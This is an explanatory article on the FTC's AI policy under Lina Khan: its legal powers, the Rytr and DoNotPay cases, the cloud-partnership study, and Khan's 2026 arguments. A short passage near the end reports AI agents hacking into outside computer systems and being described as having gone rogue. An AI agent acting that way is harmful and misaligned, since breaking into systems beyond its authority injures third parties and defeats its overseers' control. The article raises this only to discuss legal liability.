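# The Federal Trade Commission's AI policy under Lina Khan, 2021 to 2025

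## What could the FTC do about AI when Khan became chair?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices deceptive and unfair business practices and, alongside the Department of Justice, enforces antitrust law. Lina Khan, a legal scholar, chaired it from June 2021 to January 2025. During her term, generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) became a mass-market product, but Congress passed no general law on AI. The FTC therefore had to rely on powers Congress had granted for other purposes, beginning with the FTC Act of 1914. Those powers cover a very wide range of commercial conduct, but they leave the FTC much less able to stop a product before its release or make a first offender pay.

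### Five commissioners, two missions

The *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914) put five commissioners at the head of the agency. The president appoints them to seven-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. They act by majority vote, and when a seat is vacant, the remaining members keep all the agency's powers. The president picks the chair, who directs the staff and sets priorities but has only one vote. During Khan's term, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

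The FTC has two missions, consumer protection and competition, with a separate bureau for each. It enforces more than 80 statutes, by the Supreme Court's count. Some, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, apply to AI in particular settings, but the general-purpose provision is Section 5 of the FTC Act. Its central sentence outlaws unfair or deceptive acts or practices and unfair methods of competition, without naming any technology. Section 5 covers most of the economy, with exceptions for banks, federal credit unions, airlines and some other businesses that have their own regulators.

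Under the settled definition, which the FTC (2025) restates in an overview of its authority, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's choice. A shop that sells a leaky watch as waterproof has deceived its customers, even if the owner didn't know about the leak. The FTC has long applied this idea to new technology. *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission* describes a 1930 case against Vit-O-Net, which had advertised a heating pad whose magnetic field supposedly cured rheumatism. FTC staff later searched a huge volume of radio transcripts for similar false advertising.

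A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. The test Congress wrote into the FTC Act has three parts: the practice must do consumers substantial injury or be likely to, they must have no reasonable way to avoid it, and any benefits to them or to competition must not outweigh it. A phone company that bills customers for services they never ordered meets the test because customers lose money, cannot avoid a charge they do not know about, and get nothing in return. The FTC must prove all three parts, and the third can be hard to prove when a product injures some people but helps many others. The agency does not have to wait until an injury has happened, because the test also covers practices that are "likely to cause" one.

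The antitrust half of Section 5 bans unfair methods of competition, such as a dominant drinks company refusing to supply any shop that stocks a rival's cola. The ban covers anything that would violate the Sherman Act of 1890 or the Clayton Act of 1914, but how much further it goes is disputed. Under Khan, the FTC interpreted the ban as covering conduct that those statutes do not, which gave the agency more room to act against concentrated markets but also gave its opponents more to challenge.

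### From a first question to an order

Section 6(b) of the Act allows the FTC to conduct a study without suspecting or accusing any company of wrongdoing. The FTC can order companies to answer written questions about their business, their conduct and their relations with other companies. A company that ignores the order faces a daily penalty after a notice and a thirty-day grace period. The FTC may publish part of what it learns, as it did in a 2016 report on patent assertion entities, businesses that acquire patents to demand payment from alleged infringers.

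When staff suspect a violation, they can use a civil investigative demand (CID), an order much like a subpoena. A CID can compel a company to hand over documents, testify and answer questions in writing. The recipient may petition the FTC's own commissioners to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company faces contempt penalties only if it defies the court's order. Investigations are normally secret. A CID is not evidence of wrongdoing, because the FTC uses it to find out whether any occurred.

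The commissioners vote to issue a complaint when they have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law. The company can then settle by signing a consent order, in which it accepts the order's conduct terms and gives up its right to judicial review without admitting liability. The FTC takes public comments, ordinarily for thirty days, before it decides whether to make the order final. The order binds only the company that signs it. Because no judge has ruled on the legal theory behind it, the order sets no court precedent, and a competitor doing the same thing can still argue that the theory is wrong.

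A company that contests the charges gets a trial before an administrative law judge inside the agency. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the commission, the same body that approved the charges. The company can then appeal to a federal court of appeals, and the losing side there can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The FTC can also bypass this process and sue in federal district court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act for an injunction to stop the conduct.

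Instead of working company by company, the FTC can make a rule that applies to everyone. For a rule on unfair or deceptive practices, Section 18 requires the FTC to have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", to define it specifically, and to offer informal hearings with some cross-examination. These requirements are a poor fit for a market whose products change every few months. But once a rule exists, the FTC can seek civil penalties from anyone who knowingly breaks it, even for a first offence.

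### What the FTC could not do

None of these tools lets the FTC license AI developers or approve a model before release, the way the Food and Drug Administration approves new drugs. The main advance notice requirement in the FTC's overview is for mergers. Companies planning a deal above certain size thresholds must report it and wait before closing, and the agency can extend the wait by demanding more information.

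The FTC's power to make companies pay is also weak. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. For decades it worked around this by suing under Section 13(b) and asking the judge to order refunds or the surrender of profits along with an injunction. Many federal appeals courts accepted this practice, but one of them, the Seventh Circuit, reversed its position in 2019.

On April 22, 2021, less than eight weeks before Khan took office, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC could not obtain refunds under Section 13(b). The Court reversed a ruling against Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom a district court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion, according to Justia's summary, *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that Section 13(b) refers only to injunctions, and that reading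 it to allow refunds would let a "small statutory tail to wag a very large dog". The Court thought it very unlikely that Congress would have created the more restricted path to refunds in Section 19 if Section 13(b) already provided a broader one.

Congress's own nonpartisan research staff described what was left. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC had been bringing dozens of cases a year under Section 13(b), and it could still use them to stop unlawful conduct. To recover money for a first violation of Section 5, it now had to:

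- win a final order in its internal proceeding;
- bring a second suit in federal court under Section 19;
- show there that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent".

That last requirement is a serious obstacle when an AI developer's practice is new and causes real harm but is not clearly dishonest, though it is not much of one when a seller invents test results for an AI product. A bill introduced in 2021, H.R. 2668, would have restored the FTC's power to seek refunds in Section 13(b) cases, but it never became law.

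The FTC could still seek penalties from a company that broke an existing order or a trade regulation rule, and it could obtain money under certain other statutes, including the children's privacy law. Much of the appeal of consent orders was that even if a first settlement required no payment, every later breach of its terms could bring a penalty. However, a consent order binds only the company that signs it. The FTC can sometimes seek penalties from other companies that knowingly repeat a practice it has already condemned, but only if it did so in a litigated case rather than a settlement.

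### Khan's arrival and the new AI staff

Khan came to the agency known as a critic of US antitrust enforcement, a reputation that rested on "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", an article she published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2017 while still a law student. Enforcers and courts had come to judge harm to competition largely by its effect on prices, so a company that kept prices low looked harmless. Khan argued that low prices can hide market power. Amazon's investors had rewarded growth over profit, which let the company sell cheaply for years while it drew in customers and built a marketplace and delivery network that its rivals came to depend on. By the time prices rose, if they ever did, the competitors who might have held them down could be gone. The argument clearly applies to software that companies give away, as they did with the best-known early chatbots.

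Before the appointment, Khan had been legal director of the Open Markets Institute (an anti-monopoly research group), an adviser to FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, and an associate professor at Columbia Law School, according to the FTC (2021). Khan had also worked for the House antitrust subcommittee and, as Shepardson, Bose and Bartz (2021) reported in *Big Tech critic Khan becomes U.S. FTC chair*, helped write its long report on Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The Senate confirmed Khan 69 to 28 on June 15, 2021. President Joe Biden named Khan chair later that day, which surprised many people, the law firm Troutman noted in *Lina Khan Selected as FTC Chair* (2021). Democrats then held three of the FTC's five seats.

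Early in her term, in November 2021, Khan hired three critics of the AI industry as advisers: Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. All three came from the AI Now Institute, a centre at New York University that studies the social effects of AI. The FTC placed them in an informal AI Strategy Group with its technologists and Olivier Sylvain, a law professor who advised Khan on technology. Whittaker, who had founded a research group at Google, and Myers West both studied the industry's political economy, roughly who owns the technology and who profits from it. Kak had recently worked on accountability for algorithms and the regulation of biometric data. Their backgrounds suited an agency that meant to address corporate power in AI as well as faulty products.

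The FTC (2023) created an Office of Technology on February 17, 2023, under its chief technologist, Stephanie Nguyen. The office's first task was to support investigations and cases, for example by examining whether a company's claims about an AI product were "snake oil". It would also advise on policy and research and follow market trends. The FTC announced that it was hiring specialists in machine learning, data science and security, arguing that it could no longer rely on bringing in experts one case at a time. The 4-0 vote to create the office was bipartisan because the last Republican commissioner had not yet left. The Washington Times (2023) reported three days later that this commissioner was leaving.

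In November 2023 the Commission, which then had only three members, all Democrats, voted 3-0 for a resolution on AI investigations. Staff normally need a Commission resolution before they can issue compulsory demands, as the National Law Review explained in *AI Enforcement Update*. The new resolution met that requirement for ten years for products that use AI, claim to use it, or claim to detect its output. It therefore removed a procedural step but created no new legal power. The FTC said the resolution would streamline civil investigative demands while the Commission kept control over when to issue them. In the same announcement, it warned that AI could raise competition problems if one or a few companies controlled the essential inputs.

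Khan's term expired on September 25, 2024, but the FTC Act lets commissioners stay until a successor takes over. Khan remained chair until President Donald Trump named a replacement on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

### Main AI steps of the term

- **June 15, 2021:** Khan becomes chair of the FTC.
- **September 2021:** The FTC approves a resolution on compulsory demands in investigations of algorithms, including biased ones, as JD Supra later noted.
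- **November 19, 2021:** Khan announces the advisers from the AI Now Institute, Bloomberg Law reports in *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021).
- **June 16, 2022:** The FTC issues a report warning about the use of AI to combat online problems.
- **August 11, 2022:** The FTC begins to explore rules on commercial surveillance and data security.
- **February 17, 2023:** The FTC opens its Office of Technology.
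- **May 2023:** Khan publishes an essay on regulating AI in *The New York Times*.
- **November 21, 2023:** The FTC announces the ten-year resolution on AI investigations.
- **January 2024:** The FTC opens a 6(b) study of AI partnerships, and Khan sets out principles for enforcement.
- **September 2024:** The FTC announces Operation AI Comply, a group of cases over deceptive AI claims and schemes.
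- **January 2025:** FTC staff publish their report on AI partnerships, and Khan's time as chair ends.

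## Does existing law already cover AI, as Khan argued?

On May 3, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Khan (2023) wrote in *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, a *New York Times* essay, that AI tools "are not exempt from existing rules". This claim is narrower than saying that existing rules are enough. A law against fraud can apply to a chatbot and still do little about a model that breaks into other companies' computers. Khan held throughout that existing law applies to AI. She said much less in the 2023 essay about whether it would be enough, and by October 2026 she was calling on Congress to legislate.

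### The essay, risk by risk

Khan began with the Web 2.0 era of the mid-2000s, when Facebook and Google won huge audiences with free services. Khan wrote that the companies made their money by tracking the people and businesses that used them, and protected their position by buying or shutting out firms that threatened it. Khan argued that this outcome resulted from policy choices and was not an inevitable result of the technology, and that officials now faced the same kind of choice with AI. The comparison explains the essay's urgency, because most of the harms Khan feared from generative AI had not yet happened in May 2023.

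Khan then matched each risk to existing law. A handful of firms controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that smaller AI companies needed, and could use that control to exclude rivals or discriminate against them. Khan said this risk was covered by the law on monopolies and mergers and the ban on unfair methods of competition. Her essay cited the historical examples of IBM and AT&T to argue that such enforcement can help an industry grow.

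Companies were also using AI to set prices for everything from laundry detergent to bowling lanes, and Khan warned that these tools could help sellers collude or charge different customers different prices. Existing law covers these practices less well than her essay suggests. The Sherman Act's ban on price-fixing requires an agreement. A court may find one if competing sellers knowingly hand their pricing to the same software company, but there may be none if two programs separately learn that keeping prices high is profitable. Federal law on price discrimination is narrower, since it mainly protects businesses that buy goods for resale and does little for shoppers.

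Existing law was a better fit for fraud. Generative AI gives swindlers cheap and convincing text, and Khan mentioned phishing emails based on a victim's own social media posts, fake websites, fake reviews and cloned voices. The ban on deception covers a business that uses these to cheat its customers. Khan added that the FTC would look at "the upstream firms that are enabling them". Holding the supplier of a harmful tool responsible as well as its user, known as upstream liability, became the most disputed part of Khan's AI enforcement.

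The last risks came from training data. A system trained on data full of errors and bias might turn people away from jobs or housing, and one trained on private emails and chats might expose their contents. Khan argued that laws against discrimination and existing limits on exploiting personal data would apply.

Other agencies enforce much of that law, and their heads had already taken the same position. In April 2023, Khan signed the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* with Chopra of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Clarke of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. It states that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". Its examples include the consumer bureau telling lenders that a model's complexity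 is no defence for breaking credit law, and the Justice Department arguing in court that the Fair Housing Act covers software that screens tenants.

The joint statement ends with a note that it creates no new rights or obligations and has no legal effect. This fits the signatories' argument that the duties already existed. It also means that an agency suing over a biased hiring program would still have to prove a violation of the underlying statute, and could not rely on the joint statement.

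Khan's essay also proposes no new rule or statute, despite the "how" in its title. A critic can reasonably ask what an AI developer was supposed to do differently after reading it. Khan's answer, which is more convincing in some cases than in others, was that the rules are old and companies already know them. Six months later, at Stanford, Khan again said that there was no exemption from existing law, this time about antitrust, according to SIEPR's *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI*.

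### False claims about AI

Existing law works well against companies that lie about what their AI can do. In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of actions against five companies. Three of the cases involved deceptive business opportunities, a type of scheme much older than generative AI. FTC staff called these schemes "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to the law firm Reed Smith.

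The FTC also targeted DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed to warn past subscribers about the limits of the service. *AMG*, the 2021 ruling that limited the FTC's power to obtain refunds, did not prevent the payment, because the company had agreed to it.

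Advertising a robot lawyer that cannot do a lawyer's work is legally much like advertising a waterproof watch that leaks. Deciding the case does not require settling what AI is or how a model works.

Khan's Republican colleagues agreed that existing law covers AI. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) opposed another case in the same group but supported the one against DoNotPay. Two days later, in remarks to an international network of consumer-protection agencies, Ferguson (2024) said that matters for the FTC included deepfake celebrity-style endorsements and AI-generated videos that misrepresent a product. He became chair in January 2025, and under him the agency continued to cite the DoNotPay order as an example of sound enforcement.

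### Rytr and the reviews nobody found

Ferguson opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. The assistant offered 43 kinds of text, including emails, blog posts, story plots and "Testimonial & Review". A subscriber typed in a product name or keywords, chose a tone and received up to three drafts. Unlimited text of every kind cost $29 a month. Rytr had dropped the review feature by the time the FTC published its complaint.

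The Democratic majority brought two charges against Rytr. The first used a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to mislead the public. The FTC said that Rytr's drafts contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, and that a user who posted one would therefore almost certainly be posting something false. For example, a user might enter the name of a dog shampoo and get back a paragraph on how much less the dog now sheds, which nobody had reported. The second charge was unfairness, with the majority arguing that the service was likely to fill the market with fake reviews and had little or no legitimate use.

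The majority's best evidence was the number of draft reviews some subscribers generated. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) repeated the complaint's figures: 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. An honest customer is unlikely to have 10,000 products to review. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, supported the action, arguing that fake reviews reward dishonest sellers and make markets less efficient.

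The FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, argued that unfairness requires proof of harm, and that the majority had assumed users would post the drafts unchanged. She also argued that the majority had ignored the benefits. Some people, she said, would never write a review without help, and a wrong detail in a draft might remind a customer of something worth mentioning, such as a dog that had started to shed more. She conceded that some of the high-volume examples seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them.

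Ferguson concentrated on the other charge and traced its history. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer had sold clothing falsely labelled as wool to shops that knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held the manufacturer responsible because the shops' customers did not know. Later cases extended liability to the makers of punch boards designed for illegal lotteries, and to the organisers of pyramid schemes who wrote false sales material for others to repeat. Those defendants had either sold something with no honest use or made the false statements themselves, but Rytr's tool could help a real customer write a truthful review. Ferguson wrote that if possible misuse were enough for liability, the makers of pencils, printers and billboards would be breaking the law too.

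Ferguson accepted that the FTC can sometimes take action against a supplier whose product has both honest and dishonest uses, but only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The FTC had recently moved toward the same limit. Its proposed 2022 rule against impersonating businesses and government covered suppliers, and commenters objected that this would punish companies that did not know what their customers were doing. In early 2024 the FTC removed the provision and proposed a replacement that required knowledge or reason to know.

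The comparison with pencils is weaker than the argument about knowledge, because a pencil does not supply the false details and its maker does not sell it with a setting for reviews. To answer the argument about knowledge, the majority could have alleged that a company whose customers were producing reviews by the thousand had reason to know what the reviews were for. The majority had the usage figures but did not make that allegation.

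The dispute was about whether a company should be directly liable for what someone else might do with its product, not whether Section 5 applies to AI. The law firm Kelley Drye pointed out in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* that this kind of liability was new. The same question could arise over a product that doesn't involve AI, such as a printing press.

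The outgoing majority approved the final order on December 16, 2024, over both dissents. The order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The FTC set it aside on December 22, 2025, with Rytr's consent.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, had directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or undo those that "unduly burden AI innovation". In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners listed, concluded that the complaint had never described a violation of Section 5. They reasoned that an order not based on a violation protected nobody, so any burden it placed on innovation was undue. They rejected both of the majority's charges, largely for the reasons in the 2024 dissents, but kept the principle that a supplier can be liable if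 it knows or has reason to know of its customers' deception. No court ruled on the case, so the majority's theory is untested, though the FTC, which devised this use of it, has since rejected it.

### Fair notice and discretion

Holyoak was worried partly because Rytr settled. Other companies study FTC settlements and change their behaviour to avoid being next, even if a court would probably have rejected the legal theory. A developer could not learn from the text of Section 5 that offering a template for reviews was illegal. *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), from the software industry association SIIA, warned of a "chilling effect" on the whole AI industry.

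Khan's defenders can answer that the 2023 newspaper essay had announced the FTC's interest in upstream firms sixteen months before the Rytr complaint. The essay was a warning, but it did not specify which practices were illegal. Two court rulings on data security are more useful. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel company that hackers had breached three times argued that the FTC had never told it what security measures the law required. A federal appeals court ruled that the statute gave the company fair notice and let the case go ahead. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to make its security reasonable, because the order was too vague to enforce. So the FTC can enforce a general standard against new technology, but its orders must specify what a company has to do.

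A harder objection to answer is that a theory broad enough to cover almost any toolmaker would leave the commissioners to choose which toolmakers to charge. Ferguson wrote that "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI", only the power to stop unfair and deceptive practices. The usual reply is that Congress chose broad words on purpose, because it could not list every unfair practice in advance, and that the three-part unfairness test and court review keep the agency in check. Those checks do little when a company settles. In Rytr's case, the FTC changed its position when its majority changed, although the statute and the alleged facts were the same.

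### Khan's arguments of 2026

By September 2026, the debate had moved on to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, after several had hacked into outside computer systems. In a September 13 post reported in *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026), Khan wrote that there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". (Wright's article wrongly places an FTC inquiry into AI companions in Khan's tenure. The FTC opened it in September 2025, after Khan had left.) Khan then made the same case in an op-ed. *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026) cites its title, which begins "There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books" and ends with a call to use them.

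Khan was asked on television on October 4 which existing laws cover AI, and listed product liability, consumer protection, tort, cybersecurity and public nuisance, according to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026). Much of that list is state law that the FTC does not enforce, and product liability and tort suits mostly come after someone has been hurt. To explain how the FTC's own powers could apply, Khan pointed to the agency's cases against companies that had failed to protect their systems from hackers. A developer may likewise be failing to take reasonable care if its agents repeatedly break into other computers and it carries on without adequate safeguards.

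The analogy is reasonable, but the FTC would still have a lot to prove. Section 5 does not expressly prohibit releasing an unvetted model. The agency would have to show that the release caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, but some of the victims in 2026 were companies and government agencies. It would also have to show that the injury outweighed the benefits of a model that millions of people might be using without trouble.

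Charging executives would require more proof. Under the case law that Ferguson cited in the Rytr dissent, an officer is personally liable only if they had some knowledge of the practices and either took part in them or had the authority to control them. Khan's call for investigations fits that test. She said executives were describing their agents as having gone rogue, while news reports suggested that the companies had known their systems could behave this way. The Rytr complaint lacked evidence of that kind. According to IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026), Khan wanted to establish what liability might exist for "the specific executives" as well as the companies.

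AI companies often say they cannot slow down because their rivals will not. In her most unusual argument, Khan wrote that the ban on unfair methods of competition could cover a developer that behaves dangerously while "aware that doing so may compel rivals to do the same". She cited *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court decision. Keppel made penny candy for children and hid a coin in a few of the pieces, which turned each purchase into a small lottery. Competitors who thought it wrong to sell gambling to children lost business. The practice did not fit the usual antitrust categories, but the Court upheld the FTC's order against Keppel because the practice forced competitors to either do something they thought wrong or lose sales.

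An AI race does resemble the competition in *Keppel*, because a company that skips months of safety testing gets its product out first and a more careful rival loses customers. But in *Keppel* everyone could see what the practice was, and both the law and public opinion had long condemned gambling, especially for children. There is no comparable agreement on how much testing an AI model needs before release, so the FTC would first have to persuade a court that a particular release fell below some standard. *Keppel* is also more than ninety years old, and courts since the 1980s have been wary of letting the FTC go far beyond the antitrust statutes. The decision gives the agency an argument, but it did not outlaw races to the bottom in general, as the subtitle of Wright's article says.

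A serious limit of relying on existing law is that a broad statute with few specific duties leaves a great deal to whoever enforces it. Khan complained in 2026 that nobody was enforcing it. She doubted that the FTC was willing to, and said that any reports of its investigations into AI companies deserved "a huge grain of salt" because the president now controlled what the agency did.

In the same interview, Khan said that "Congress needs to legislate" and cited railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as precedents, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). This is consistent with the op-ed, since a government can enforce existing laws while writing better ones. But the precedents show how much Section 5 leaves out. New medicines and nuclear plants need a regulator's approval in advance, and the FTC has no power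 to require that for AI models.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) made a broader case for new law that December. They argued that governments build up regulatory debt when they stretch laws written for other industries and purposes to cover new technology. This is similar to the "technical debt" programmers build up when they patch old code to meet a deadline and make every later change harder. Like Khan in 2023, they blamed part of the problem on a failure to deal with the big internet companies in time. They proposed a new expert agency, which Congress would have to create.

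## Why did Khan focus on control of computing power, data and models?

The FTC can sue a company that lies about its chatbot whenever it discovers the lie. A market that has closed around a few companies is much harder to reopen. Khan thought AI could close early, because the companies best placed to dominate it already owned what other developers needed. She made the argument briefly in the May 2023 essay and more fully in speeches in 2024:

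1. AI developers need computing power, data and skilled engineers, which are all scarce or expensive.
2. A few large companies control much of the supply.
3. Those companies also sell AI products.
4. They can therefore shut out competing developers, charge them more, or favour their own products.

In a July 2024 speech at Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, Khan said, "If you control the raw materials, you can control the market" (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, 2024). The argument holds only if a company that can shut out a rival also has a motive to do so, and it may make more money by serving the rival.

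### Renting from a rival

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes an AI stack that runs from chips through cloud computing, data and models to applications. For example, a start-up might make software that fills in insurance claims for dentists, using its own model, which it trained on dental paperwork and runs on servers rented from a large cloud company. That cloud company might also sell a competing model and its own claims tool.

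The start-up depends on its rival at nearly every layer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design AI chips that customers can rent through their clouds but can't buy, and software written for one kind of chip may not run on another. AI servers have been so scarce that some developers reportedly waited months for them, so the cloud company could make the start-up wait behind other customers. If the cloud company also runs a large platform full of users' posts, it has training data that the start-up can't get. It could also bundle its claims tool with office software that the dentists already use.

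Whether the cloud company would do any of this depends on whether it would profit. Suppose the start-up pays it $1 million a year for computing, of which $300,000 is profit. Cutting off the start-up makes financial sense only if enough dentists then switch to the cloud company's own tool to more than replace that profit. If the start-up can move to another cloud in a week, the cloud company loses the fees and gains no dentists. If moving takes a year and the start-up runs out of cash first, cutting it off may well be profitable. Much of Khan's case therefore depends on how hard it is to switch cloud providers.

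### IBM, AT&T and national champions

Khan's evidence that government intervention helps came mostly from history. Until 1969, IBM included software in the price of its computers, so independent software companies had to compete with something customers had already paid for. IBM announced separate prices that June, five months after the Justice Department sued it for monopolisation, and an independent software industry developed. In 1956, AT&T had settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license its existing patents, including patents on the transistor, mostly free of charge.

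The IBM example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company also had commercial reasons to charge for software and the government dropped the lawsuit in 1982, after thirteen years. The evidence on AT&T is better. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that the 1956 settlement led to a lasting rise in innovation outside telephone equipment, but they found no effect within it, where AT&T could still exclude competitors. This supports Khan's worry about companies that own an input and also compete with the people who need it, but it also suggests that opening up the input may not be enough.

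In March 2024, Khan responded to the objection that the United States needs its largest technology companies to be strong because they are competing with China. Speaking at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, she argued against protecting such companies as "national champions". She cited Boeing as a warning. It became the only American maker of large airliners when it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and a panel had blown out of one of its 737s in flight two months before she spoke. Khan argued that a company without domestic rivals has less reason to maintain quality, and that the country has to keep relying on it when things go wrong.

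Boeing is only one example, and it still had to compete with Airbus. The objection about China also has some merit in AI, where large companies can make investments that no start-up could match. Microsoft's capital spending, for example, reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI. But that doesn't mean companies able to spend so much need protection from antitrust law.

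### Nvidia, Arm and the cloud partnerships

The FTC's clearest success with its argument about control of AI inputs came before ChatGPT's release. In December 2021, it sued to stop Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from buying Arm, a British company whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also license. The purchase would have made Nvidia a supplier to its own rivals. Khan later said that FTC staff had concluded the merger would hold back the next generation of chips. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, so no court decided the case.

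The big cloud companies' deals with AI developers were harder to challenge because the cloud companies weren't buying the developers outright. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI. Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to public reports that FTC staff collected. In other deals, such as Microsoft's with Inflection, a large company hired a start-up's leading staff and licensed its technology without acquiring the start-up.

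In January 2024, the FTC opened a 6(b) study of the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. It ordered the five companies to provide their agreements, the reasoning behind them, information on how the partnerships worked in practice, and any analysis of their effects on competition. Staff collected answers through September and published their report on January 17, 2025, three days before Khan's time as chair ended.

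The most striking finding concerned where the money went. The AI developers had to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's own cloud services, an arrangement that staff called "circular spending". The cloud companies also received equity and a share of revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. The developers got discounted computing power. Staff identified three matters to watch:

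- **Inputs:** a cloud company might limit other developers' access to computing power, and the partnerships could also tie up engineering talent.
- **Switching:** contracts and technical barriers could make it hard for a developer to change clouds.
- **Information:** a cloud company could learn about its partner's models, finances and customers, then use that knowledge to build competing products.

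Staff did not find that any of this had harmed competition. They wrote that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They also anonymised or combined much of the evidence to protect trade secrets, so outsiders cannot easily tell which company had which rights. Khan was firmer in the FTC's press release, saying the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose sensitive information.

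Both Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from the part about future risks. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip that part or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". But he shared some of Khan's concern, and wanted the FTC to make sure that the big technology companies did not control AI innovators in order to blunt a threat to themselves. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought the report left "no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI markets. She suggested that future work could examine whether contracts like those in the partnerships restrict free speech.

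The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* dismissed the report as a "nothing-burger". That is too harsh, since the contract terms are informative, but they show only what the cloud companies were able to do, not that they did it.

### What happened to the market

Khan was right that developing leading AI models is extremely expensive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected models to cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. FTC staff quoted a cloud company as saying that the results of AI training depended mostly on how much computing power was available.

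The concentration these costs produce is partly efficient. A large data centre can keep expensive chips busy by sharing them among thousands of customers, and a start-up that rents them doesn't have to build its own data centre. This is compatible with Khan's argument, because a cheap service can still leave its customers dependent on it. But the efficiency makes some remedies unattractive, because if the FTC broke up an efficient cloud business, the dental start-up might end up paying more.

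The growth of the cloud companies' partners is a bigger problem for Khan's prediction. Anthropic, whose models compete with Amazon's and Google's, received financing from both companies and became one of the fastest-growing start-ups ever. It was worth $965 billion by June 2026, when it had just filed confidentially to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). OpenAI also grew enormously and became less dependent on Microsoft. Four days after the FTC published its report, Microsoft announced that it would no longer be the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's new computing capacity. In November 2025, OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud deal with Amazon.

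A defender of Khan could reply that both companies still relied on a few giants for computing power, and had given up equity to get it. Start-ups without such backers would be a better test, but there is little public evidence about them. One episode fits her argument, although the supplier was an AI developer and not a cloud giant. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a coding start-up, with only a few days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic was selling its own coding tool. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and cited a shortage of computing power. Khan had warned start-ups that suppliers might refuse to serve competitors in this way, though such refusals may be lawful.

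### Open weights

In the Y Combinator speech, Khan said that open-weight models could free start-ups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". If the dental start-up builds on a model it has downloaded, the supplier can't raise the price or withdraw it. The start-up can also spend money on its product that it would otherwise have spent training a model from scratch. Khan compared this with Linux, the free operating system on which many technology companies have built their businesses. The comparison is imperfect because a large model still needs expensive chips to run, so open weights reduce a start-up's dependence on developers more than its dependence on cloud companies.

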